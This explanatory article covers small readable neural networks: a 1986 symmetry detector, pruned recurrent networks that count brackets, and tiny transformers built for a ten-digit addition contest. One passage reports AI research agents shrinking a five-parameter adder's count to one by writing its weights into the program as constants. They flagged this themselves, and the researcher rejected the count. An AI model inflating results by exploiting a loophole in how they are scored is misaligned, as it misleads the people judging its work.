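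Training can also produce waves without a wave-shaped activation function. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) used a network whose activation function squares its input. He gave a formula for periodic weights that solve modular addition and presented evidence that standard optimisers find the same solution. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports sinusoidal weights for the same task and activation function under a different training procedure. Gromov's network, however, has a separate input for every possible value of each number, so the wave is stored across those inputs and there are no bits to weight by place.

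### The 1986 symmetry detector

Place-value weights had appeared decades earlier in a network of ordinary sigmoid units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to decide whether a row of six bits reads the same in both directions, as 011110 does. It has two hidden units, one output unit and 17 parameters. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the first hidden unit had these weights:

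| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |

Mirrored inputs have weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the three sizes are close to the ratio 1:2:4. The second hidden unit has almost the same weights with every sign reversed. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off when the weighted inputs cancel. The output unit then turns on because its own bias is positive.

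The inputs cancel only for symmetric patterns. To prove this, take the ratio as exactly 1:2:4 and divide the weights by 3.6. The first hidden unit then receives

4(x₁ − x₆) − (x₂ − x₅) + 2(x₃ − x₄).

Each bracket is −1, 0 or 1. If the pattern is symmetric, all three brackets are 0, and so is the sum. Conversely, suppose the sum is 0. The terms with factors 4 and 2 are even, so x₂ − x₅ must be even, and therefore 0. Dividing the remaining terms by 2 gives 2(x₁ − x₆) + (x₃ − x₄) = 0. By the same argument, x₃ − x₄ is 0, and so is x₁ − x₆. An asymmetric pattern therefore always gives a non-zero sum. This sum is positive for one of the two hidden units, which turns on and switches the output off.

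Each hidden unit converts each half of the row into a number from 0 to 7 and subtracts one from the other. This is easy to follow, but it compares two quantities, whereas a person designing with gates would more likely compare the bits pair by pair. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the solution before training produced it. The cancellation depends on the mirrored weights being equal, so it is sensitive to noise, but the 1:2:4 ratio keeps every asymmetric pattern well away from zero.

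The 1:2:4 ratio is common but not essential. A modern rerun, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the network from 30 random starting points. Twenty runs classified every pattern correctly. Of these, 17 had weights near 1:2:4, though not always in the same positions, and the other three had somewhat different ratios. The ten failed runs ended with accuracies between 87.5% and 94%, where 87.5% is the score of a network that always answers "not symmetric".

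Checking a row of 2k bits for symmetry amounts to testing whether two k-bit numbers are equal. Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022) note in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* that a single linear equation can do this only with weights that grow exponentially with k. For a row of 64 bits, the doubling pattern would make the largest weight about two billion times the smallest, and float32 could not hold every packed half exactly. They avoid the large weights by using several equations instead of one, with weights that do not grow with k.

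## Pruned recurrent networks that count in small steps

In a later project, Primozic tried to get readable programs by pruning tiny recurrent networks trained on logic tasks. He removed more than 90% of the weights from most of them and drew what remained as graphs, which he called Bonsai networks. Some of these graphs translate directly into a few lines of code. One of the networks matches brackets by moving a number up and down in steps of 0.04.

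He took the idea from Mordvintsev (2022), in *Differentiable Finite State Machines*. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. Mordvintsev replaced each fixed choice with probabilities, so that an ordinary optimiser could adjust them, and allowed up to eight states. During training, he penalised machines that spread their time over many states. After training, he kept only the most probable choice at each point, which left an ordinary state machine. When the task was to replace every 1 in a string with 111, all 1,000 training runs produced the same three-state machine.

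These finite-state machines are readable by design but not always correct. When the task was to replace every fourth 1 with 0, 217 runs found a four-state machine, but only 84 of those machines were the intended counter. The others fitted the one training string and would fail on different inputs. A finite-state machine also needs more states to count higher. A recurrent network's state is a list of real numbers, so it doesn't have this restriction.

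### A penalty on the number of weights

Bonsai networks use Ameo, the wave-shaped activation function from the adder, and represent false as −1 and true as 1. In a standard recurrent network, the new state is also the output. Primozic gave the states and the outputs separate units so that every unit in the finished graph does the same calculation.

He first tried to drive weights to zero with an L1 penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each weight's absolute value to the loss. This did not work well, and his best guess was that Ameo needs fairly large weights to represent logic gates compactly. For example, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* gives a single unit that computes "if a then b, otherwise c" with weights of −1, 3 and 2 and a bias of −1. An L1 penalty adds thirty times as much to the loss for the necessary weight of 3 as for a superfluous weight of 0.1.

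Primozic wanted every non-zero weight to cost about the same. With the default settings in his published code, the penalty for a weight w is

0.1 · [tanh(100(|w| − 0.1)) + tanh(10)] + 0.001 · |w|

and the code averages this over all the weights in a table. Since tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, the bracket is 0 when w = 0 and rises to 2 as |w| passes 0.1.

| Size of the weight | Primozic's penalty | L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 |
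|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1001 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2002 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.2015 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2030 | 0.30 |

The penalty for a weight of 3 is only about 1% larger than for a weight of 0.2, so the optimiser can still tune the weights the network needs. But the tanh is saturated on both sides of the step, so the optimiser has almost no slope to follow (below 10^−33 at a weight of 0.5). The formula therefore ends with a very small L1 term, which Primozic found important for pulling unnecessary weights towards the step.

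Apart from that term, the penalty roughly counts the weights with magnitude above 0.1. It doesn't measure how many digits each weight needs, and weights well below 0.1 add almost nothing to it.

### From a trained network to a graph

Recurrent networks usually start with every state at 0, but in these networks 0 is neither true nor false. A network would need extra units to recognise the first step and set up its states, which Primozic estimated could take dozens of parameters. He let the optimiser adjust the initial states instead, which made the graphs smaller and easier to understand. He did not count these constants as added complexity in the graph, although training still has to find their values.

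At first Primozic stopped training once a network reached perfect accuracy, usually after 5 to 15 minutes, and the resulting graphs were too tangled to read. Then he left a run going while he was out for a few hours. The sparsity penalty stayed level for thousands of training batches and then suddenly dropped, while the error on the task remained almost exactly zero. Primozic compared this to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly after much more training. In his run the answers were already correct, and only the number of weights in use changed. He suspected that the optimiser's momentum, which keeps it moving in the direction of recent steps, helped it through a temporary rise in error, but he had no data to support this.

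He then converted the trained network into a graph in three steps:

1. He set all weights below a certain size to zero. To choose the cutoff, he ran the graph on random inputs for tens of thousands of steps and took the highest value at which it still computed the target function. He did the same for the biases.
2. He rounded the remaining weights, biases and initial states as coarsely as the same test allowed. This quantization removed no connections but made some solutions easier to follow.
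3. Starting from the outputs, he traced the connections backwards and deleted every unit he did not reach.

One small network had to output the previous input, or −1 at the first step. Its two recurrent weights were 1.57 and −0.00017, and the cutoff removed the second. The finished graph is equivalent to a program that stores −1 at the start, then at each step outputs the stored value and replaces it with the current input.

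### Delay lines and logic gates

A network trained to output the input from two steps earlier became a delay line, with one state passing its value to the next. Ameo turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1 along the way, but the weights restore the original sign before the signal reaches the output.

Another network had to repeat the values −1, −1, 1 without any input. Primozic expected a loop of three states passing their values around. Training found a solution with two, S0 and S1. At each step the output is S1. The next S0 is true when S0 and S1 are equal, an operation called XNOR, and the next S1 is NOT S0. Starting from true and false, the states go through this cycle:

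| Step | S0 | S1 | Output | Next S0 (XNOR) | Next S1 (NOT S0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | −1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | −1 | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | 1 | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | −1 | false | false |

Step 4 is the same as step 1, so the cycle never reaches the fourth combination, S0 false and S1 true. If the network started there, XNOR would give false and NOT would give true, so it would stay there and output 1 forever. The rule therefore works only with suitable initial states.

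A single Ameo unit can compute XNOR or NOT, as it could XOR. XNOR uses two weights of 1 and a bias of 1, and NOT uses a weight of 1 with no bias. Each weighted sum is a full unit from the nearest point where the output changes sign, which is a large margin.

Primozic also borrowed Mordvintsev's task of replacing 1 with 111. His network again used two states. After each step, S0 is true if the input was 0, and S1 is true if the input was 0 and the one before it was 1. At the next step, the output is 1 if S0 is false, S1 is true or the new input is 1. A single unit combines these three conditions. Substituting the definitions of S0 and S1 shows that the output is 1 if any of the last three inputs was 1.

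### Counting brackets in steps of 0.04

The bracket network reads a sequence such as ( ), with −1 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. After each bracket, it should output 1 if every bracket so far has a partner and −1 otherwise. Primozic capped the nesting depth and generated only valid sequences, in which every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. A finite-state machine needs nine states to track depths from 0 to 8.

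The trained network stores the depth in a single state. Each opening bracket lowers the state by 0.04, and each closing bracket raises it by 0.04. This required Primozic to switch to the piecewise linear version of the Ameo activation function, which outputs exactly −z for an input z between −1 and 1. The simplest unit that counts this way multiplies the old state S by −1 and the input x by −0.04. The activation function reverses the sign of the sum, so the new state is S + 0.04x.

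The counter works only while its value stays between −1 and 1. Beyond that, Ameo turns around. If this simple unit starts at 0 and reads only opening brackets, it behaves as follows:

| Open brackets | 0 | 1 | 8 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.96 | −1 |

From depth 25 on, the state alternates between two values and no longer tracks the depth. After 26 opening brackets it is at −0.96, so 24 closing brackets bring it back to 0 while two brackets are still open. Starting at 1 instead of 0 would double the limit to 50, because the usable range is 2 wide and each bracket takes up 0.04 of it. Reducing the step to 0.01 as well would raise the limit to 200 but leave a gap of only 0.01 between a balanced sequence and one with a single open bracket.

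The output has to change from 1 to −1 across this gap. No part of the straight-line function is steeper than 1, so a single output unit needs a weight of about 50 on the counter to turn a difference of 0.04 into a difference of 2. The gap is also so small that a 1% error in one weight, which would be harmless in the gate networks, can change the answer. If the weight on the old state is −0.99 instead of −1, the state after eight opening and eight closing brackets is 0.024 instead of 0, and the next opening bracket lowers it only to about −0.016. A threshold halfway between 0 and −0.04 would then wrongly classify the sequence as balanced.

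A second state alternates between slightly positive and slightly negative each step. Primozic could see that the output unit combined this oscillator with the counter to form a threshold, but wrote that he was not completely sure why the network needed it. A likely explanation is parity, since a balanced sequence always has an even number of brackets and the answer after an odd number must be −1. If the oscillator marks the odd steps, the counter only has to separate depth 0 from depth 2 or more, which doubles the gap to 0.08 and halves the weight the output unit needs. Removing the oscillator and checking which steps went wrong would test this explanation.

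The counter is easy to describe, and in that sense much of this network is readable. But the description has to include the step size and the range of the activation function, because they determine where the network fails. The sparsity penalty did nothing to discourage such a small step. If the 0.04 is a single weight, it added about 0.00004 to the penalty under the default settings, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary weight. Pruning did not ensure that the network worked at greater depths either, since a graph only had to pass tests like the training examples, whose depth was capped.

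### Four logic gates in one network

The hardest task Primozic got a network to solve had three inputs. Two were bits to combine with a logic gate, and the third controlled when the network moved to the next gate in the repeating order XOR, AND, NOR, NAND. (NOR is true when both bits are false, and NAND is true unless both are true.) He needed a larger network with a second recurrent layer, and many attempts failed before one worked.

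The graph has two visible parts. Primozic plotted the states of the first part over time and found that they track the current gate. One signal cycles through low, zero, high and zero, advancing only when the third input is on. It is zero for two of the four gates, and a second signal, which follows the pattern high, high, low, low, tells those two apart. The first signal has three levels, so even this readable part uses more than true and false values.

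The second part applies the chosen gate to the two bits, and Primozic wrote that he would not pretend to understand how. It contains long chains of units, two of which have six inputs each, some of them redundant. There are only 16 combinations of gate and input bits, so the correct outputs are easy to list, but the list doesn't show how the units produce them.

He also tried to train a network to imitate a miniature computer processor, with instructions as inputs and stored values as outputs. Larger networks became slow and unstable to train, and he gave up. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later reported that sparsity made small groups of units understandable to people in much larger models, but making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult.

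### An argument about large weights

When Primozic posted the project on LessWrong, one commenter objected that large weights require a lot of information, and suggested penalising the total number of bits in the network. Primozic replied that by "large" he meant anything above 1. Almost all logic gates can use whole-number weights and biases with the Ameo activation function, and training produced whole numbers in many units without any pressure to do so. If every weight were a whole number, the network would be discrete and take little space to store. Primozic described this as the ultimate goal of the work, but he had not managed to train such a network outside very simple examples.

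The commenter then asked why he did not use binary weights, which can take only two values. Binary weights would rule out the bracket counter. If every weight is −1 or 1, and the biases and initial states are whole numbers, the straight-line version of Ameo can only produce −1, 0 or 1. A network would need at least two of these three-valued states to distinguish nine depths, and more units to update them.

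The size of a weight is a poor guide to how much information it contains. The weight of 3 in the "if a then b, otherwise c" unit takes two binary digits and a sign. The step of 0.04 is much smaller but, like 0.1, has no exact binary form. A step of 1/32, or 0.03125, would take very few bits and return the counter exactly to its starting value. A penalty on bits could favour that step over 0.04, whereas Primozic's penalty hardly distinguishes them.

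A second commenter, Adam Pearce, objected to the activation function instead. He wanted the network to learn useful structures on its own before anyone tried to understand them, but he acknowledged that doing everything at once might be too hard.

According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), in 2022 Lan and colleagues trained recurrent networks with a penalty on description length, and these learned several formal languages perfectly. The networks failed on Dyck-2, the language of balanced brackets of two kinds, because the search did not find a solution.

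## Hand-coded transformers that add ten-digit numbers

Place-value coding also appears in some of the smallest transformers that add two ten-digit numbers. Most of them come from AdderBoard, a contest that the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up in early 2026. He had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do the task with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people soon made smaller ones. The leaderboard ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately, and in April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports one with 5, which an AI research agent designed in October.

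### What the contest allows

The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. Contestants can choose how to lay them out, for example with the digits reversed, provided the layout is fixed and does not encode the answer. The network must have at least one attention layer and must output the sum one digit at a time, with each digit appended to the input before the network computes the next. The surrounding program may append the digits, but it may not do anything specific to addition, such as pairing up digits or storing a carry.

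A checking program tests each entry on 10,010 sums. Ten are edge cases, such as the largest inputs and the longest carries, and the other 10,000 are random pairs that are the same for every entry. An entry must score at least 99% to qualify, and nearly all the hand-coded ones score 100%.

The ten edge cases matter because random sums rarely test long carries. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A set of 10,000 random sums has only about a one in five chance of including a carry that passes through five places in a row.

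Papailiopoulos counts unique parameters, so a value that the network uses in several places counts once. The total includes learned position encodings but not fixed ones.

### The whole sum in one activation

The leading hand-coded transformer in late February 2026 had 36 parameters. Its designer, Alex Litzenberger, explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026) that he wanted one value to hold the running sum. The network never handles a carry. It reads the digits in their usual order, padded with zeros, as in 0000000347+0000000285=, and writes an 11-digit answer. The input begins with a start token, which is 11 positions before the plus sign, and the equals sign is 11 positions after the plus sign.

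To add the numbers, the network must multiply each digit by its place value. The place values come from ALiBi, an established way to give a transformer information about word order, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Litzenberger set the reduction to log 10, about 2.303, per position. Softmax raises e to the power of the score, so each additional position divides the result by 10. One attention head uses this to measure how far each digit is from the last special token. The first digit after the start token gets a factor of 0.1, the second 0.01, and so on. These are the place values of a ten-digit number, scaled down. The factors start again after the plus sign and after the equals sign, where they are negative.

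Ordinary softmax would spoil this pattern, because its shares always add up to 1. A single token's share would stay at 1 however low its score fell. Litzenberger therefore used a variant, Softmax1, which adds 1 to the total before dividing:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

This alone does not give exact powers of ten, because e^(sᵢ) also appears in the divisor. For a token whose score starts at 0, the weights at distances 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.0909, 0.0099 and 0.000999, so the leading digit would count for 9% less than its place value. Litzenberger adds a bias of −30, which makes every exponential about 10^13 times smaller. The divisor then differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^13, which keeps the error in a ten-digit number below 0.001.

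The first layer's feedforward units multiply one weighted sum by the ReLU of another, so they can multiply each digit by its place value. The second layer then attends equally to all the tokens. With N tokens, this gives the sum of the products divided by N + 1. The network computes 1/(N + 1) separately, by averaging a 1 that only the start token carries. It scales the candidate answers by this value, so the division cancels out of the comparison.

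The network subtracts the digits it has already written from the sum, so the activation always holds the part of the answer still to be written. To choose the next digit, the network multiplies d + 0.5 by the current place value for each digit d and picks the d whose product is closest to the remainder. Two ReLU units with weights of 1 and −1 compute each distance. The added 0.5 makes the network round down. Without it, a remainder of 672 would give 7 for the hundreds, because 672 is closer to 700 than to 600.

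For 347 + 285, the remainder starts at 632. Leaving out the leading zeros above the thousands, the steps are:

| Place value | Remainder | Distances for the two closest digits | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 0: 132 (from 500); 1: 868 (from 1,500) | 0 |
| 100 | 632 | 5: 82 (from 550); 6: 18 (from 650) | 6 |
| 10 | 32 | 2: 7 (from 25); 3: 3 (from 35) | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1: 0.5 (from 1.5); 2: 0.5 (from 2.5) | tie between 1 and 2 |

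Choosing the last digit results in a tie unless that digit is 0, because the remainder is a whole number from 1 to 9, equally far from the candidates on either side. Litzenberger writes that the network has to round up there. In exact arithmetic, the same tie occurs earlier at a non-zero digit followed only by zeros. For 347 + 253 = 600, the hundreds digit is a tie between 5 and 6. Adding 0.5 to the running sum at every step would break all these ties. For a sum ending in 2, the final remainder would become 2.5, which matches the digit 2 exactly, and the earlier digits would stay the same.

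Even with that correction, the margin is only half a unit in a sum of up to 20 billion, or one part in 40 billion. Telling such values apart takes about 35 binary digits. Float32 has 24, and between about 8.6 and 17.2 billion its numbers are 1,024 apart, so it stores 12,000,000,000 and 12,000,000,300 as the same number. Litzenberger used float64, and said on Hacker News that this version is impossible without it. The network also relies on cancellation, since it gets the last digit by subtracting nearly all of an eleven-digit sum.

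The network is readable by the definition used here, although it does not add the way people learn to at school. It can be described as a short program that forms the sum, subtracts what is already written, and takes the digit whose midpoint is nearest. The description has to specify float64, which limits the length of the numbers because it holds only about 16 decimal digits.

### Anchoring a softmax at e^80

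Another entry, by fblissjr, has 33 parameters and also runs in float64. According to the leaderboard, it uses ALiBi to build a running sum that determines the carry, together with "e^80 softmax anchoring". The anchor probably serves the same purpose as Litzenberger's bias.

Suppose one token, the anchor, has a score of 80 and a value of 0, while the digits have scores of 0 or less. The anchor adds e^80, about 5.5 × 10^34, to the softmax denominator. The digits add so little that each digit's weight is almost exactly its own exponential divided by e^80, whatever the other digits' scores are. If the scores fall by ln 10 per position, the weights fall tenfold. Ordinary softmax then produces a weighted sum of the digits instead of an average, but the sum is tiny and a later weight has to scale it back up.

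This method needs a wide numerical range. A digit with a score of 0 gets a weight of e^−80, about 1.8 × 10^−35. Four places further on, the weight would be 1.8 × 10^−39, below the point where float32 starts to lose significant digits, and ten places on it would be close to the smallest positive value float32 can represent. Float64 can represent much smaller weights, and it is precise enough to keep a long running sum.

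A place-value sum has to be precise even if the network only uses it to decide a carry. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the top digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts ten places lower. A network that reads this carry from a place-value sum has to distinguish 0.9999999999 from 1.

### Writing from right to left

Carries are easier to handle from the lowest digit upwards. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimated that a recurrent network could probably do the task with fewer than ten parameters, using one unit for the current digit and another for the carry. A transformer has no hidden state to store a carry in, but it can attend to the digits it has already written and compute whether there was a carry.

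Let s be the sum of the previous pair of digits and o the digit that the network wrote for them. If the pair produced no carry, s − o is 0, or −1 if a carry had come in from the place below. If it did produce a carry, s − o is 10 or 9. A single threshold anywhere between 0 and 9 separates the two cases. For 347 + 285, with the lowest digit first, this gives:

| Place | Current pair | s − o for the previous pair | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
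|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 + 8 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 + 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0 + 0 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published code of N8python, in *MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, lists every weight of a network that works this way. It uses the layer design of Qwen3, a family of language models, with two layers and float32 numbers. Qwen3 has rotary position encoding, which turns queries and keys through an angle proportional to their position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. From the weights, the network carries out these steps:

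1. The two attention heads in the first layer look back 23 and 11 positions. With this input layout, those are the positions of the previous digits of the two numbers. Adding the results gives s.
2. Two units in the first feedforward part compute ReLU(s − o) − ReLU(s − o − 1). This is 0 if s − o is 0 or less and 1 if it is 1 or more, so it gives the carry. The leaderboard's descriptions of similar networks refer to units like these as hinges.
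3. The heads in the second layer look back 22 and 10 positions and fetch the current pair of digits. Adding the carry gives the total t.
4. Three more units compute t − 10 × (ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)), which subtracts 10 when t is at least 10. The result is the digit d.
5. The output scores for k = 0 to 9 follow the parabola 2kd − k², which is highest at k = d.

This is school addition, and each step matches a few identifiable weights. The code still looks hard to read, with weights such as 60,353.305 next to 0.000029977213. These weights are there because layer normalization shrinks s twice, until one unit of it is only 0.0005, and a weight of about 60,000 scales this back up to 30. Qwen3 uses a smoothed version of ReLU, but at 30 per unit the smoothing has little effect, so the large weights also sharpen the hinges.

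Despite its large weights, this network does not need high precision. The fourth step, where the result falls from 9 to 0 as t goes from 9 to 10, is the most sensitive to error. An error of about 0.05 in t, roughly one part in 400 of the largest total (19), could push the result halfway to the next digit. The comparable figure for Litzenberger's running sum is one part in 40 billion. The required accuracy stays the same for longer numbers because the network holds only one column at a time.

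*Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)*, by Arch222, describes a network with the same input layout and a similar plan, which uses rotary offsets to find the previous and current digits and piecewise-linear units to handle carries. The network has 22 parameters by its designer's count, with only one layer and three numbers per token. It added 100,000 test pairs correctly. It doesn't support longer numbers because the offsets depend on the length of the input, though the arithmetic would still work.

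### The five-parameter adder

Ganesan's AI system, which runs language models as research agents, produced the 5-parameter network from the contest rules in eight minutes for $1.05. The agent worked out the weights analytically. The input is the ten digits of the first number, a 0, the ten digits of the second number and another 0, followed by the answer digits generated so far. Each digit is therefore 11 positions away from its counterpart in the next number.

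A fixed wave with a period of 11 marks the positions, so corresponding digits are at the same point of the wave. A single attention head can therefore find all of them, whereas N8python's network needs two heads for a pair. In this network, one head averages the current pair. The other attends one place lower and computes (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of the previous pair, o is the digit written for that pair, and the division by 3 comes from averaging over three digits. The carry test then has to distinguish 0 or −1/3 from 3 or 10/3.

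The network's five parameters are:

| Parameter | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 2π/10 | Converts a digit to an angle, and back again at the output |
| λ | 60 | Concentrates attention on the matching positions |
| κ | 30 | Makes the carry gate sharp |
| β | 1.5 ω | Sets the carry threshold halfway between 0 and 3 |
| g | 2 | Turns the average of the current pair into their sum |

The carry gate is a sigmoid. With κ = 30 it is so far into saturation that its output is within a trillionth of 0 or 1. The score for each possible digit k is then

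cos(ω × (current sum + carry − k))

The score for digit k is highest when k equals the total or differs from it by 10. For a total of 13 the network therefore writes 3, without any units to test whether the total has reached 10. The digits are arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and the network uses a repeating wave in the same way as Primozic's binary adder.

The correct digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81, and the network picks the correct digit as long as the total is within 0.5 of its true value. This margin is larger than in N8python's network, which has far more parameters. The network passed the contest's test with all 10,010 sums correct, and did so again with two other sets of random pairs. With random weights in place of the five chosen ones, it scored zero.

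The smallest entries on the April leaderboard also find digits with repeating positional encodings. The 10- and 12-parameter networks by lokimorty and the 20-parameter network by yieldthought use a rotary encoding with a period of 19 and a hinge for the carry. Two older entries, with 50 and 66 parameters, use a wave with a period of 11 and select the output digit with a parabola. Of the 21 hand-coded entries, only the two that build place-value sums with ALiBi are listed as needing float64.

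Low precision and school addition are not enough to make a network small. *ALTA* (2024) compiles ordinary programs into transformers, and its addition program also goes from digit to digit with an explicit carry. The compiled network has six attention heads and a feedforward part at least 884 units wide, with one unit for each rule the program needs. It takes two more layers than there are digits, so 12 for ten-digit numbers. ALTA's program moves pointers along the input and keeps track of its progress internally, whereas the AdderBoard networks get much of this from the position encoding and the loop that feeds the digits back. They also use a weighted sum where the compiled network uses separate rules.

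### Counting to 95, 36, 9 or 1

Litzenberger gives several parameter counts for his design. Some change only the counting rule, while others also change the network slightly:

| Count | What changes |
|---|---|
| 95 | Every non-zero entry in the weight tables counts |
| 36 | Copying a value unchanged is free |
| 28 | The network reuses the input digits' values for the candidate answers |
| About 22 | Some attention heads use rotary encoding in place of weights |
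| About 12 | The table that turns tokens into vectors does not count either |

His code, *TinyAdder*, includes another version with 9 parameters. This count includes each distinct number only once and excludes sequences such as 0, 1, 2, …, which a built-in function generates. He admits in the code's notes that this stretches the rules.

In the Hacker News thread *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, ks2048 (2026) objected to the count of 36 parameters. The code contains a 14-by-5 table, and ks2048 argued that all 70 numbers in it could be called parameters, even if they are easy to set by hand. Litzenberger replied that most of them are zero and that an equivalent sparse table has 14 entries. He doesn't count a zero as a parameter because leaving out a connection is enough to specify it.

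A connection with a weight of 0 does no arithmetic, which is a reason to leave it out of the parameter count. But a sparse table also has to record the positions of its non-zero entries, and those positions are part of the design. Leaving out the zeros can change the count a lot. N8python's count of 343 includes every entry, and only 167 of them are non-zero. Arch222's network has 22 parameters in its own documentation and 31 on the leaderboard.

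Ganesan's agents exposed a bigger gap in the rules. In a later session, they took two and a half minutes to cut the 5-parameter network to one parameter by writing 60, 30, 1.5 and 2 into the program as constants. The network's calculation stayed the same. The agents warned that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights, and Ganesan did. His stricter rule counts any constant that acts as a weight, which brings the network back to five parameters. He gives the previous record as 6, which is disputed, or 10 by a strict count.

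Even the total of five depends on which numbers count as parameters. Someone chose the period of 11 for this task, but it does not count because it belongs to a fixed position encoding. The same is true of the log 10 that supplies all the place values in Litzenberger's network, though he concedes that it arguably should count.

Sharing values can also lower the parameter count without making a network simpler. In the 5-parameter design, κ only has to be large, and a sharper carry gate would work at least as well. Setting κ to 60, the same as λ, would apparently give a 4-parameter adder under the contest's rule that shared values count once.

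## Trained transformers that add ten-digit numbers

The hand-coded adders show that a transformer can add with very few parameters, but someone chose each parameter with the solution in mind, whereas training starts from random numbers. The smallest trained adder so far appears to be a 57-parameter transformer that Zarechnev (2026) describes in *MicroAdder*, a write-up he produced with the AI model Claude. It gets all 10,010 sums in the AdderBoard test right and takes about five minutes to train.

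The network reads both numbers and writes the sum starting with the ones digit. It has one layer, and each token's vector has five entries, two for the digit and three for its position.

| Part | Parameters | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Digit arc | 3 | Turns each digit into a point on an arc |
| Learned positions | 6 | Mark the equals sign and the answer's eleventh digit |
| Query and key matrix | 12 | Compares positions |
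| Rotation angle | 1 | Lets attention point one place ahead |
| Attention output | 10 | Reduces what attention collects to one number and adds it to the vector |
| Feedforward input | 10 | Feeds two units that detect carries |
| Shared matrix | 10 | Produces the attention values, the feedforward output and the final answer |
| Normalization weights | 5 | Rescale the five entries of the vector |

### Digits on an arc

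The three numbers for the digits are a radius, a starting angle and a step. Training produced a radius of 11.07 and a step of about 7.7°, placing the digits 0 to 9 at ten points along a 69° arc of a circle. The network chooses its answer by taking the dot product of its final two-number output with each of these same points and picking the digit with the highest score.

This choice works only because the points lie on a curve, which lets every digit score highest for some output, as on the parabola in several hand-coded networks. On a straight line, a middle digit could never outscore both ends. Even when the output points exactly at the right digit, the neighbouring digits score only 0.9% less, compared with 19% less in Ganesan's five-parameter network, where the digits go all the way round the circle.

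Spreading the ten digits around a full circle would separate them by 36°, more than the short arc does, though Zarechnev calls the arc's spacing near-optimal for telling them apart. A likelier reason for the short arc is that it is almost straight, so averaging two points comes close to adding the digits. If the circle is turned so that the middle of the arc points to the right, each digit's height can be measured as a fraction of the radius. The heights of 2 and 3 then add up to −0.53 and those of 0 and 5 to −0.50, while every pair of digits that adds up to 6 gives between −0.40 and −0.37. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the previous version of the network, also explains the addition by the height of the averaged point.

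### Positions and normalization

A fixed formula places the ten digit positions on a ring of radius 3.5, at intervals of 36°, and raises each one 0.15 above the last. Digits with the same place value share a position, whether they belong to the first number, the second or the answer. Attention depends only on position, so the two input digits in each place get equal weight, as addition requires.

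When the network predicts a digit, the latest token is the digit one place lower, so attention has to point one place ahead. Queries and keys come from the same matrix, which on its own would make the attention score from position 3 to position 4 equal the score from position 4 to position 3. Rotating the queries by a learned angle, 28° in the final network, removes this symmetry.

The position formula is a fixed encoding, so it adds nothing to the count of 57 parameters. Its radius and rise are close to the values that an earlier, 74-parameter version had learned, 3.56 and 0.17. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with a stricter rule. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters and most stored tables count. Under this rule, MicroAdder would have 67 parameters if the program stored the formula's four constants and the six zeros that mark the plus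 sign and the end of the answer as frozen parameters.

The network normalizes its vector before attention, before the feedforward part and before the output. Each time, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies the entries by the same five weights (3.64, 3.38, 3.18, 3.57 and 14.92). The last weight, more than four times as large as any other, multiplies the entry that rises by 0.15 per place. Zarechnev calls the result a position-sensitive gate, but the name doesn't explain how it helps the network add.

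The 67-parameter version weighted a digit's horizontal coordinate by 0.40 and its height by 6.57, so height counted about 16 times as much. The guide's explanation fits those weights well, but it may not apply to the final network, which weights the two coordinates almost equally.

### How the network carries

Zarechnev describes the carry in two incompatible ways. In his introduction, he writes that a one-layer network cannot pass carries through its earlier outputs, because it has not written them yet, so it must look ahead at the input digits. Later he writes that the network learned "autoregressive carry propagation" when he forced it to reuse weights, meaning that it uses the digits it has already written. The later description is almost certainly right for the final network.

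The argument in the introduction would apply to a network that writes the highest digit first, as language models usually do. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that these models look only one digit ahead and fail when a carry cascades further. MicroAdder writes the lowest digit first, so at each place it has already written the lower digits.

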